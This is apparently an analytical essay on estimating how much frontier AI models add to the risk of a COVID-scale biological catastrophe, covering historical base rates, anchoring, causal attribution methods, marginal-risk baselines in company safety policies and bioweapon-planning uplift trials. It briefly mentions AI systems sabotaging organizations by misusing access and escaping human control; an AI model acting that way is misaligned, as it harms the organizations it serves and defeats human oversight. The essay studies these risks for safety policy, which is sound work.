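If the 1977 influenza counts, there has been one global epidemic of this kind in 80 years, or 1.25% a year. Curves fitted to past epidemics suggest that about one in five of those that kill more than 200,000 people go on to kill more than 10 million. *Global health 2050* (2024) implies a similar share. It counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19, so two of at least eight events (1918 and COVID-19) reached that scale. Applying the one-in-five share to 1.25% gives a 0.25% annual chance of an epidemic of this kind that kills more than 10 million people.

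Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, started instead from a detailed assessment of research on potentially pandemic pathogens. That assessment put the yearly chance that an accident in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002–0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four to include other countries, which gave 0.016–0.8%. The 0.25% estimate falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak confirmation.

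**Attacks by non-state groups.** In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food in Oregon restaurants with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s without any confirmed deaths, then turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Letters containing anthrax mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people and sickened 17 others.

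These are the famous cases, and most others did less harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report 42 incidents of bioterrorism from 1972 to 2014, including hoaxes and threats, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. They also report 24 biological crimes with no political motive between 1990 and 2015, which together caused one death. No attack in either list approached COVID-19's scale. For the 54 years from 1972 to 2025, the upper bound is 5.5% a year. This is the highest of the four classes only because the period is the shortest.

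Extending a curve gives an estimate instead of a bound. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a tail index of 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism and assumed one attack a year. They were studying attacks that could kill five billion people, but the same method gives a 0.03% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million. However, their curve starts at one death, and most of the incidents they counted killed nobody. Counting only fatal incidents, of which there was one in 43 years, lowers the yearly chance to about 0.0007%.

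Neither figure is very reliable. Salmonella rarely spreads far from person to person, and anthrax almost never does, so even a much more successful version of the Oregon or anthrax attacks wouldn't have started a pandemic. A curve fitted to such attacks is weak evidence about contagious weapons.

**State weapons programs.** Governments have put much more effort into biological weapons. The histories that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used describe seven offensive programs before 1945 and nine between 1945 and 1994. They also record 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons from 1915 to 2000, about one every five years. Because many occurred during the world wars, the researchers halved the rate from 20% to 10% a year. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused 330 casualties on average, though one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

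No program is known to have caused a pandemic in the 111 years from 1915 to 2025, which gives an upper bound of 2.7% a year. The programs in the researchers' table ran for roughly 280 years in total, so counting years of activity instead gives a bound of about 1.1% per program per year. To use that bound, a forecaster would need to know how many governments have a program today. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate a 1% yearly chance of a biological warfare disaster that kills thousands or tens of thousands. If the tail index of 0.5 also applies to states, about one in 100 attacks that kill at least 1,000 people would kill at least 10 million, and the yearly chance of an attack that deadly would be 0.01%.

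| Class | Period | Events on COVID-19's scale | Yearly rate from the count | Yearly chance from a curve or smaller events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | 1889–2025 | 4 | 2.9% | 0.5–1.7% |
| Laboratory escapes | 1946–2025 | None confirmed | Below 3.7% | 0.25% |
| Non-state attacks | 1972–2025 | None | Below 5.5% | 0.0007–0.03% |
| State programs | 1915–2025 | None known | Below 2.7% | 0.01% |

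The highest estimate is about 4,000 times the lowest, but the upper bounds differ by only a factor of two because they depend solely on the length of each record. A record of 50 or 100 years without a catastrophe is too short to distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.001%.

A human-caused epidemic could come from any of the last three classes, so their rates add up. The total is about 0.3% a year. Nearly all of that comes from laboratory escapes, whose rate is based on one disputed outbreak in 1977. Deliberate attacks, the subject of the CB-2 threshold, contribute only 0.01–0.04% a year.

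Counting one event under a different cause can change the rates a lot. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. If it did, the natural rate falls from 2.9% to 2.2%, and the laboratory rate rises from 0.25% to 1.25%.

Other events belong to more than one class. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, so the incident was both a laboratory escape and part of a state program. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory. An attack by someone with that training is weak evidence of what a model could do for amateurs. The World Economic Forum's list of influenza pandemics includes the 1977 pandemic but doesn't mention that people may have caused it.

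### Anthropic's check against history

In an appendix to its February report, Anthropic wrote that the threats it prioritizes should pass "sanity checks considering historical analogies". It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, "unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change historical patterns". Its other criteria include high expected harm, a clear role for AI and a lack of early warning signs.

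The rule is sensible, but Anthropic's main biological threat depends on the exception, because terrorists have rarely used biological weapons and have killed few people with them. If Anthropic ranked threats only by what non-state attackers have done, chemical weapons would rank higher than biological ones, because Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack killed more people than all the bioterrorism recorded above. Anthropic ranks biological weapons higher because pathogens have caused some of the worst catastrophes in history. It takes the frequency of attempts from one class of events, terrorist attacks, and the possible damage from another, natural pandemics.

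That combination is legitimate if an attacker could produce something that spreads like a natural pandemic. The record of past attacks can't establish this, so the argument has to rest on biology and what AI models can do.

If "AI might help" were enough to satisfy the exception, almost every threat would qualify, because a general-purpose model can help a little with almost any crime. A useful reason has to identify what has kept the attacks rare and show that AI removes that obstacle. Anthropic does this fairly well for nuclear weapons, which it dropped from the threshold because materials are a bigger obstacle than knowledge.

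The reason such events are rare is less clear for biological weapons. Few people may want to start a pandemic, or those who do may lack the skill. Aum Shinrikyo failed even though it had money, trained scientists and, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the explicit aim of causing human extinction. Its failure could support the view that expertise is the main obstacle, since the cult made technical mistakes that a good model arguably would have corrected. But the failure also fits the view that the obstacle is hands-on practice, or the difficulty of running a competent research program inside a paranoid cult, so this one case can't show which view is right.

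The opposite error is to dismiss the record entirely because AI is new. Many people who think about extreme risks expect the future to differ from the past. In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, reported in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the typical participant put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than a billion people before 2100 at 10%, against 5% for a natural one. The philosopher Toby Ord considers an engineered pandemic 300 times as likely as a natural one to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. They may be right, since technology is changing much faster than natural diseases. But people who reject the record need other evidence to limit their estimates.

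One way to limit the exception is to state its size. For non-state attacks to become as likely as natural pandemics to kill 10 million people, AI would have to multiply the higher estimate above by about 90, or the lower one by about 4,000. A trial in which a model doubled attackers' success would fall far short of supporting a claim that AI had this effect.

Anthropic can justify some precautions without claiming that a catastrophe is likely. At a yearly chance of 0.03% and a cost of $8.5–28 trillion, the expected loss is $3–9 billion a year, and a model that doubled the risk would add the same amount. This is a good reason to spend money on safeguards, but a much weaker reason to tell the public that a catastrophe is likely.

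### When the named disaster misleads

A threshold that names COVID-19 also gives people a number, or at least an image, before they make an estimate. Psychologists call the effect anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The participants knew the number was irrelevant, and paying them for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

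This finding has held up better than many from the same period. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four later anchoring experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. In one, they told some participants that the distance from San Francisco to New York was more than 1,500 miles and others that it was less than 6,000 miles, then asked them all to estimate it. All four effects replicated and were generally larger than in the original studies. Anchoring is less reliable when people are deciding what something is worth to them. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated a well-known experiment on how much people wanted to be paid to listen to an annoying noise, and found a much weaker effect.

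Anthropic's phrase "comparable to or worse than" has the same form as the question about the wheel. An expert who considers whether a weapon could be as bad as COVID-19 before estimating its severity may well give an estimate that is too close to the severity of COVID-19. This could push the estimate up for a weapon that would probably fizzle out, or down for one that could kill hundreds of millions. Whether this happens to the experts who advise AI companies is an open question, but a company could easily test it by mentioning COVID-19 to half of its panel and the 1918 influenza to the other half, then comparing their answers.

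Policymakers have acted on a vivid comparison before. In 1976 a swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. It looked related to the 1918 virus, and fear of a repeat led the US government to vaccinate more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign after some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralyzing illness. The officials had some reason for concern because a new virus had spread between people. But while they could see from 1918 how bad a pandemic could be, they had little evidence about how likely one was. The same scare produced the surge in research that may have led to the 1977 outbreak.

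A disaster also changes the world it happened in, so a repeat wouldn't meet the same conditions. The 1977 virus descended from the one that killed 50–100 million people in 1918, but it killed about 700,000. The strain was probably milder, but many older people were also immune because they had caught similar viruses before 1957. Medicine changes too. HIV was fatal to almost everyone who caught it in the early 1980s, but treatment now prevents about 1.5 million deaths a year, according to Our World in Data.

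After COVID-19, governments know how to develop and test a vaccine within a year, which should make a similar virus less deadly. But people who resented the lockdowns may not accept them again. Unlike a natural outbreak, an attack could also use a pathogen chosen because existing vaccines don't stop it. A pathogen identical to the one that caused COVID-19 might therefore do far less damage than it did in 2020, while a different one with the same natural ability to spread and kill might do more. To judge whether a pathogen would be "as bad as COVID-19", a developer has to consider the world it would spread in as well as the pathogen itself.

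Some philosophers see a further problem with the historical record, which is that people cannot find in their own past a disaster that would have prevented them from existing. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name. Suppose a disaster had a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Only 0.05/0.55, or 9%, of the histories with survivors would contain the disaster, so survivors who relied on their own past would greatly underestimate the danger. Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that humanity would probably not have lasted this long if such disasters were common, so a long history without one is evidence that they are rare. The dispute matters for estimates of human extinction, but hardly at all for disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Even at 27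 million deaths, COVID-19 killed about one person in 300, so almost everyone who could have recorded it survived.

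## Causal evidence: how much of a catastrophe can be assigned to one model

Past disasters give a rough idea of how often the world suffers an epidemic like COVID-19. To work out how much of that risk comes from its own model, a developer has to compare the actual world with one in which the model doesn't exist, but nobody can observe the second world. Lawyers, epidemiologists and climate scientists have dealt with versions of this problem. Their methods work fairly well when there is one cause to remove, but less well when several companies offer nearly the same model.

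### Where the "but for" test breaks down

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist caused the injury, because the cyclist would otherwise have been unhurt. Meta put the same test into its policy on frontier models, under which a model meets the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" (quoted in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*).

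The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose two arsonists light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed. Under the test, neither arsonist caused the loss, because the house would have burned down without his fire. The same problem arises when either of two AI models could guide an attacker through the same difficult step.

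Some harms need several causes together. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Four of the five mines would have had to protect him to prevent the disease, so each mine can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference.

Many legal scholars prefer a different test for such cases, which is whether something was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Every mine passes this test, because it forms a sufficient pair with any other. A model that supplied one missing step in a weapons project would also pass, and so would the attackers' money, their laboratory and their equipment supplier. The test identifies causes but doesn't measure how much each contributed. "But for" reasoning doesn't divide responsibility either, because if an attack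 would have failed without the model and also without the team's virologist, each is responsible for 100% of it.

A model might also just speed up something that would have happened anyway. If it shortens a weapons program by a year, the program's attack in 2029 might otherwise have happened in 2030. The model would then seem to have added nothing to a count of attacks over the decade. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out a similar problem in 1988: a chemical can harm people by bringing forward cancers they would have developed later, without adding any cases over their lifetimes.

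Speed also affects whether a project succeeds. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each year of finding and stopping a secret program. A program that needs three years finishes 73% of the time, and one that needs two years finishes 81% of the time. If the model saves a year, it would be responsible for one in ten of the programs that finish. To estimate this, a developer would have to know how quickly governments find such programs, which doesn't depend on the model.

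### Necessary and sufficient causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. Let P1 be the chance of the harm with the cause and P0 the chance without it. Pearl defines three quantities:

- The probability of necessity applies when the cause was present and the harm happened. It is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the cause.
- The probability of sufficiency applies when the cause was absent and the harm didn't happen. It is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the harm.
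- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that the harm happens with the cause and doesn't happen without it.

These are hard to calculate in general, because each one refers to something that didn't happen. They become simple if the cause never prevents the harm and if no hidden factor makes both the cause and the harm more likely:

Necessity = 1 − P0/P1

Sufficiency = (P1 − P0)/(1 − P0)

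Necessity and sufficiency = P1 − P0

The last of these is Δ(s), the model's contribution to the yearly chance of passing a severity threshold. In the first section's invented example, a model doubled that chance from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000. Its probability of necessity is 50%, meaning that if a catastrophe did happen, there would be an even chance that it would not have happened without the model. Its probability of sufficiency is about one in 20,000, so releasing the model would almost certainly not lead to a catastrophe that year. Both numbers are correct, so a company could accurately quote the second and its critics the first.

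The two numbers also need different evidence, and a model's share of a risk is much easier to estimate than the size of its contribution. If a model multiplies attackers' chance of success by k and changes nothing else, its contribution is (k − 1) × λ × p × q(s), so a developer has to estimate the risk that existed already. That risk cancels out of the probability of necessity, which is the model's share of the total risk, leaving 1 − 1/k. If a trial showed that a model doubles attackers' chance of success, the probability of necessity would be 50% at any severity threshold, even if nobody knew how likely an attack was.

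The formula is this simple only because of its assumptions. If a model also prevents some catastrophes, for example by helping to develop vaccines, the formula gives only a lower bound on the probability of necessity. If the model encourages new attackers or helps to design a pathogen that spreads further, k alone is no longer enough to calculate that probability.

### How climate scientists remove a cause

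Climate scientists have the most developed method for estimating P0 and P1. They call 1 − P0/P1 the fraction of attributable risk, the share of an event's probability that would be absent without a given cause. It has the same formula as the probability of necessity.

The best-known early example concerns the summer of 2003, which was probably Europe's hottest in at least 500 years. In *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003* (2004), Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen asked how much human activity had raised the risk of such a heatwave. They called whether human activity had caused it an "ill-posed question", because almost any such event could have happened by chance. They set a threshold for average summer temperature over a large part of the continent at 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average, which only 2003 had exceeded since records began in 1851. Then they ran a climate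 model with and without human influences such as greenhouse gases, and used past observations to correct the size of the simulated warming.

"Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003" gives a best estimate of 0.75 for the fraction of the risk attributable to human influence, meaning that human influence had made such a summer four times as likely. It reports more than 90% confidence that the fraction was above 0.5, which means that the risk had at least doubled. The paper could make these estimates even though such a summer had happened only once in 153 years.

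*Causal Counterfactual Theory for the Attribution of Weather and Climate-Related Events* (2016), by Alexis Hannart, Judea Pearl and colleagues, applied Pearl's terms to the same summer. Human emissions were very probably a necessary cause of the heatwave but almost certainly not a sufficient one. The answer depends on the period considered. If emissions raise the yearly chance of a heatwave from one in 1,000 to one in 250, the probability of necessity for a single year is 75% and the probability of sufficiency is 0.3%. For at least one such heatwave in 1,000 years, the probability of necessity falls to 36%, because one would probably have happened anyway, and the probability of sufficiency rises to 95%. Anyone who assigns part of a catastrophe to an AI model therefore has to say whether they mean a catastrophe this year or one at any time this century.

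A share of the probability also differs from a share of the damage. *Attributing human mortality during extreme heat waves to anthropogenic climate change* (2016), by Daniel Mitchell and colleagues, estimated that climate change caused 506 of about 735 heat deaths (69%) in central Paris during the summer 2003 heatwave, but only 64 of about 315 (20%) in London.

Researchers can also use large sets of simulations to estimate the chance of events that have never happened. After record rainfall flooded parts of southern England in the winter of 2013–14, Vikki Thompson and colleagues at the UK's Met Office examined more than a thousand simulated winters. They first checked that the simulated rainfall had the same statistical properties as the real record. In *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (2017), they estimated a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would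 break the existing record in south-east England, and a 34% chance of a record somewhere among the regions of England and Wales they studied. They could count extreme months in the simulations rather than fit a curve to a short record and guess the shape of its tail.

This is possible because climate models rest on well-tested physics and scientists can compare them with weather observations every day. Researchers can simulate thousands of years and remove the greenhouse gases while leaving everything else unchanged. The atmosphere also doesn't adapt strategically, whereas an attacker who loses access to one AI model can look for another.

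Researchers could study some parts of AI risk in a similar way. Epidemiologists can simulate how a pathogen spreads, and experimenters can measure how people perform a task with and without a model. But nobody has a tested simulation of who decides to build a weapon, how they choose their tools, and what they do when a plan fails. There is no long record of such decisions to test a simulation against, and the few people who make them try to keep them secret. A researcher could simulate a million years of attacks, but the results would only reflect the researcher's assumptions about the attackers.

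Even in climate science, estimating the effect of all human influence is easier than estimating one company's share. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025), by Yann Quilcaille and colleagues, estimated the shares of 180 large producers of fossil fuels and cement. Depending on the producer, its emissions alone were enough to make possible 16 to 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in the preindustrial climate. Emissions are easier to attribute because a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, and each additional ton adds some warming. An AI model, by contrast, may add no risk if an equally capable one already exists.

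### Five models and one risk

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five equally capable models are public and that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1.0%. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, and the risk would stay at 1.0%. If all five models disappeared, the risk would fall to 0.2%.

Each model then has a marginal risk of zero, while the five together add 0.8 percentage points. The fraction of attributable risk is also zero for each model and 80% for all five. Adding up the individual results therefore doesn't give the joint one.

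The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a joint result by averaging each contributor's added effect across every order in which they could arrive. If the companies release their five models one at a time, the first raises the risk from 0.2% to 1.0% and gets credit for all 0.8 percentage points, while the other four get none. Each model comes first in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so its average credit is 0.8 × 24/120, or 0.16 percentage points.

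The method is more useful when models differ. If one of the five were stronger and raised the total to 1.5%, its Shapley share would be 0.66 percentage points, made up of the 0.5 that only it could add and a fifth of the 0.8 that any of the models could have added. The other four would still get 0.16 each.

But a Shapley share doesn't predict what would happen if a company withdrew its model. Withdrawing one of the five equal models would not reduce the risk, even though its share is 0.16 points. Shares also depend on which other models are counted. Adding a sixth equal model would cut each share to 0.13 points without changing the total risk. If one of the original five companies had released the sixth model, that company's combined share would rise to 0.27 points. Dividing the risk by model and dividing it by company are both reasonable, and Shapley's method doesn't determine which to use.

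The example also assumes that attackers switch models without any trouble. Williams and colleagues doubt this, because an attacker may not know which model is the most helpful or may find it hard to use. They think it even less likely that a second dangerous model adds nothing, because attackers can combine models with different strengths. If attackers were spread evenly over the five models, and one in ten gave up when their usual model disappeared, withdrawing one model would cut the yearly risk by 0.016 points, so a company that reported zero would be slightly understating its model's effect.

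Accidents differ from misuse because each risky model can add its own chance of a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could double the total risk. The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that marginal risk is an excuse, and compares an AI developer to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The excuse can fail even if marginal risk is the right measure. If ten other laboratories were equally careless and their accidents were independent, this laboratory would still add about 0.9 percentage points to the monthly risk. Other developers' recklessness substantially reduces one developer's marginal risk only if they would have caused the same catastrophe anyway, or if the total risk is already very high.

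In the post's discussion, the author argues that with only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk, meaning the risk one developer adds, should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disagrees, giving a hypothetical case in which the risk is already 86.4% and a third developer adds 2.88 points, about one thirty-first of the new total. Judging by marginal risk alone would therefore make joining look more acceptable as the existing risk rises.

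### Which world to compare with

The example also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the 0.2% risk without the five current models reflects some help from the general-purpose models of 2023. Without those older models, attackers would have only the open web, and the risk would be 0.15%. Without AI of any kind, including specialized scientific software, it would be 0.10%.

| Baseline | Yearly risk in that world | Added by one current model | Sum if all five companies report |
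|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' current models | 1.0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Best models of 2023 | 0.2% | 0.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Open web without general-purpose models | 0.15% | 0.85 points | 4.25 points |
| No AI | 0.10% | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |

The same model adds either nothing or almost all of the risk, depending on which row's baseline is used. The first baseline hides the risk that the five models create together. The others count that shared risk five times, once for each model, so the reported contributions add up to 4 to 4.5 times the total risk. An older baseline is better for noticing a danger, but it greatly overstates how much one company could reduce that danger by acting alone.

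Companies have used most of these comparisons. According to Williams and colleagues, Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, while Microsoft's comparisons include models that anyone can already download. Anthropic often compares a new model with its own earlier ones. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, the company concluded that the model didn't raise the risk from misalignment beyond what it had assessed for Mythos Preview.

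Researchers who build risk models tend to use a baseline without any AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, compared with no significant use. This measures the joint contribution of all models, so the result shouldn't be assigned to any one of them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does the same for language models but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. People can't lose control of AI in a world without it, so the probability without AI (P0) is zero and the fraction of attributable risk is 100%.

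The argument for measuring marginal risk became prominent in 2024, in a debate about whether companies should let anyone download their models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues observed that many people who warned about such models had not checked what people could already do without them. A chatbot adds little risk if it gives dangerous instructions that a web search also finds. They proposed that researchers first describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defenses, then present evidence of any added risk, and finally consider how easily society could defend against it and how uncertain the evidence is. They found that the research then available wasn't good enough to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

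That criticism of the evidence was fair, and it still applies to any test without a comparison group. It also allowed for the baseline to change. Comparing a model with the internet made sense when there were few capable models, but each new release adds to what people can already do.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean, and warns that with a post-AI baseline every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if every company accepts any release that adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the current yearly risk, ten releases that each add 0.08 points would all be accepted, and together they would raise the risk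 from 0.2% to 1.0%.

Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others use its model as their new baseline. As of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. A company can only make that comparison properly if it knows what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, but rivals don't publish everything and companies struggle to assess even their own models. A company also benefits from overestimating the danger of a rival's model, because its own safeguards then seem less necessary.

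Koessler and colleagues had already worried in 2024 that each company could cite the recklessness of the others, and Raman and colleagues considered it a slippery slope to use existing models as a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues repeated the warning in April 2026 and listed, as an unsolved problem, how to measure risk in a way that still detects a rising total. These arguments are about incentives and partly draw on one another, and none of them measures an actual rise in the risk of catastrophe. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on any company's motives, and it is easy to confirm from the policies that they share no baseline.

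Older industries use relative standards without the same problem. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk should stay level or fall. Airlines also can't use a rival's worse crash record to justify relaxing their own maintenance. A new AI model, however, is usually available alongside its competitors, so it can add to the total risk even if it is no worse than they are.

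Downloadable models make the baseline harder to lower again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can later publish a model it has kept private, but can't take back one that others have copied. If one of the five models in the example were downloadable, even an agreement among all five companies might not bring the risk down to 0.2%. Tse and colleagues add that running and modifying the largest such models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the added misuse risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers, who are the ones the CB-2 threshold is about.

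### Anthropic's two measures of risk

Williams and colleagues trace how Anthropic has changed its position on how much competitors should affect its safeguards. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024 its policy allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little risk. The company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act.

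In its 2026 policy, Anthropic gave up the commitment to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable whatever others did. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. In the five-model example, that argument holds for a single company, because withdrawing would do it a lot of harm and leave the risk at 1.0%. But all five companies can make the same argument, and if they do, nobody removes the 0.8 points of risk that they jointly add.

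Anthropic reports both marginal risk and absolute risk, the level if every developer were like Anthropic, to keep the joint problem visible. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes this as a way for the company to signal that it considers industry-wide risk too high. Mowshowitz, usually a critic of Anthropic's risk reports, liked that the August one covered both.

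Marginal and absolute risk have sometimes received the same rating. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic called its contribution "very low but not negligible" in February and believed the same description applied to absolute risk. Both ratings could be right, but a scale of a few words is too coarse to show whether the absolute risk equals the marginal risk or is ten times higher.

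Marginal and absolute risk can both be low when the actual total is high. Suppose one of the five companies has safeguards that stop 90% of the added risk, while its rivals have none. Its marginal risk is zero because attackers use the other models. Its absolute risk is also low, because the models would together add only 0.08 points if every company copied its practices. But the rivals haven't copied them, and the models actually add 0.8 points. A reader who saw only the company's marginal and absolute risk could easily miss this, so a company in that position should also estimate the risk from the industry as it is.

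Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, according to The Next Web, after discovering that its filters against biological weapons hadn't run on some contractors' conversations. The earlier report hadn't considered those contractors' platforms as a source of risk. The reason for the revision was unrelated to the models' abilities, so a model's contribution also depends on who can reach it and through which safeguards.

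Anthropic didn't name a baseline for the CB-2 threshold until May 2026, when it added the example of a world with only 2023's models. A fixed year prevents the slow drift that worries the critics, because a rival's release can't make Anthropic's model look less capable. But the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year, as fewer scientists work the way they did in 2023. The recommendation for models that cross the threshold is that attackers should not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't specify a baseline. A developer could therefore measure ability against 2023 and the change in risk against its current rivals.

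### Assigning blame and estimating a contribution

Anthropic distinguishes how much damage a biological attack could do from how much of that damage could reasonably be attributed to AI. It wrote in February that the second "would depend on the specifics of the case", including how much AI had helped the attackers and what they would have done without it. A developer making the estimate before an attack has no specific case to examine, so it has to consider many possible attackers and weight each by how likely it is.

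Investigators working after an attack already know that someone attempted it, that it succeeded and how many people it killed, so they have little need for the forecaster's estimates of λ, p and q(s). If the attackers left records, investigators may also learn which model they used and for which steps. They still have to judge what the attackers would have done without the model, but only for one known group instead of everyone who might ever try. If the model was downloadable, investigators may not find out whether or how the attackers used it, since, as Tse and colleagues point out, the developer can't observe how people use such a model or trace misuse to a source.

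Courts have also developed ways around the "but for" test. Williams and colleagues note that in cases like the asbestos worker's, some jurisdictions hold every company liable even though no single company's precautions would have prevented the disease. California's Supreme Court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about a hormone drug given to pregnant women that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. The daughters couldn't tell which manufacturer had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. If one of the five models had 60% of the market, the same rule would assign it 0.48 of the 0.8 points, three times its Shapley share. Either method could be a fair way to divide payment for damage, but neither can be used to predict what would change if the company behind that model acted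 differently.

A company deciding whether to release a model needs such a prediction. Anthropic made a conditional one in a footnote to its discussion of sabotage, in which an AI system misuses its access to an organization. It reasoned that if AI models raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50%, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half as large as the expected harm from the catastrophe. The fraction of attributable risk would be one third. Converting either fraction into deaths or dollars requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe would be without the models.

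Laws and policies differ in which of these estimates they require. Meta's threshold applies the "but for" test to a future event, so all five models in the example would pass. OpenAI's rule for relaxing its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones requires a before-and-after comparison, because the change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" (quoted by Williams and colleagues). Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" also requires a before-and-after comparison.

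California's SB 53 combines the two kinds of question. Companies have to assess in advance whether a model could "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, but courts normally look for a material contribution afterward, and the term doesn't obviously require that the harm would have been avoided without the model. If it doesn't, all five models could pose a catastrophic risk under the law, even though each has a marginal risk of zero. This seems sensible for a law that applies to every large developer at once. If regulators required all five companies to adopt the same safeguards, those safeguards could remove at most the joint 0.8 points, so regulators should compare that figure with the cost of the rule.

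## Experimental evidence: trials of what a model adds

Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't, because a company can't observe a world without its model. Researchers give both groups the same task and have graders score the results. In the best designs, researchers assign people to the groups at random, and the graders don't know who had the model's help. The difference in scores is evidence about k, the factor by which a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success.

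Because giving participants the real task would be unethical, they write a plan or do harmless laboratory work that takes similar skills. Researchers call this substitute task a proxy.

Two early trials, both of models now long out of date, found no statistically significant benefit from using a model, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In a 2024 study by the think tank RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot. The same year, OpenAI ran a trial of GPT-4 with 100 experts and students.

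### Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic published what is still the most cited result. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

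| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant still made critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to ruin the attempt.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but so close to it that the company couldn't rule out that additional risk and released the model with stronger safeguards.

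That caution was justified, because the trial is too small to distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from one of 2.8. If the ± figures are margins of error on the averages, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. If one control participant had scored 20 to 25 points lower, the control group's average would have been 22.5% instead of 25%, and the ratio would have been 2.8.

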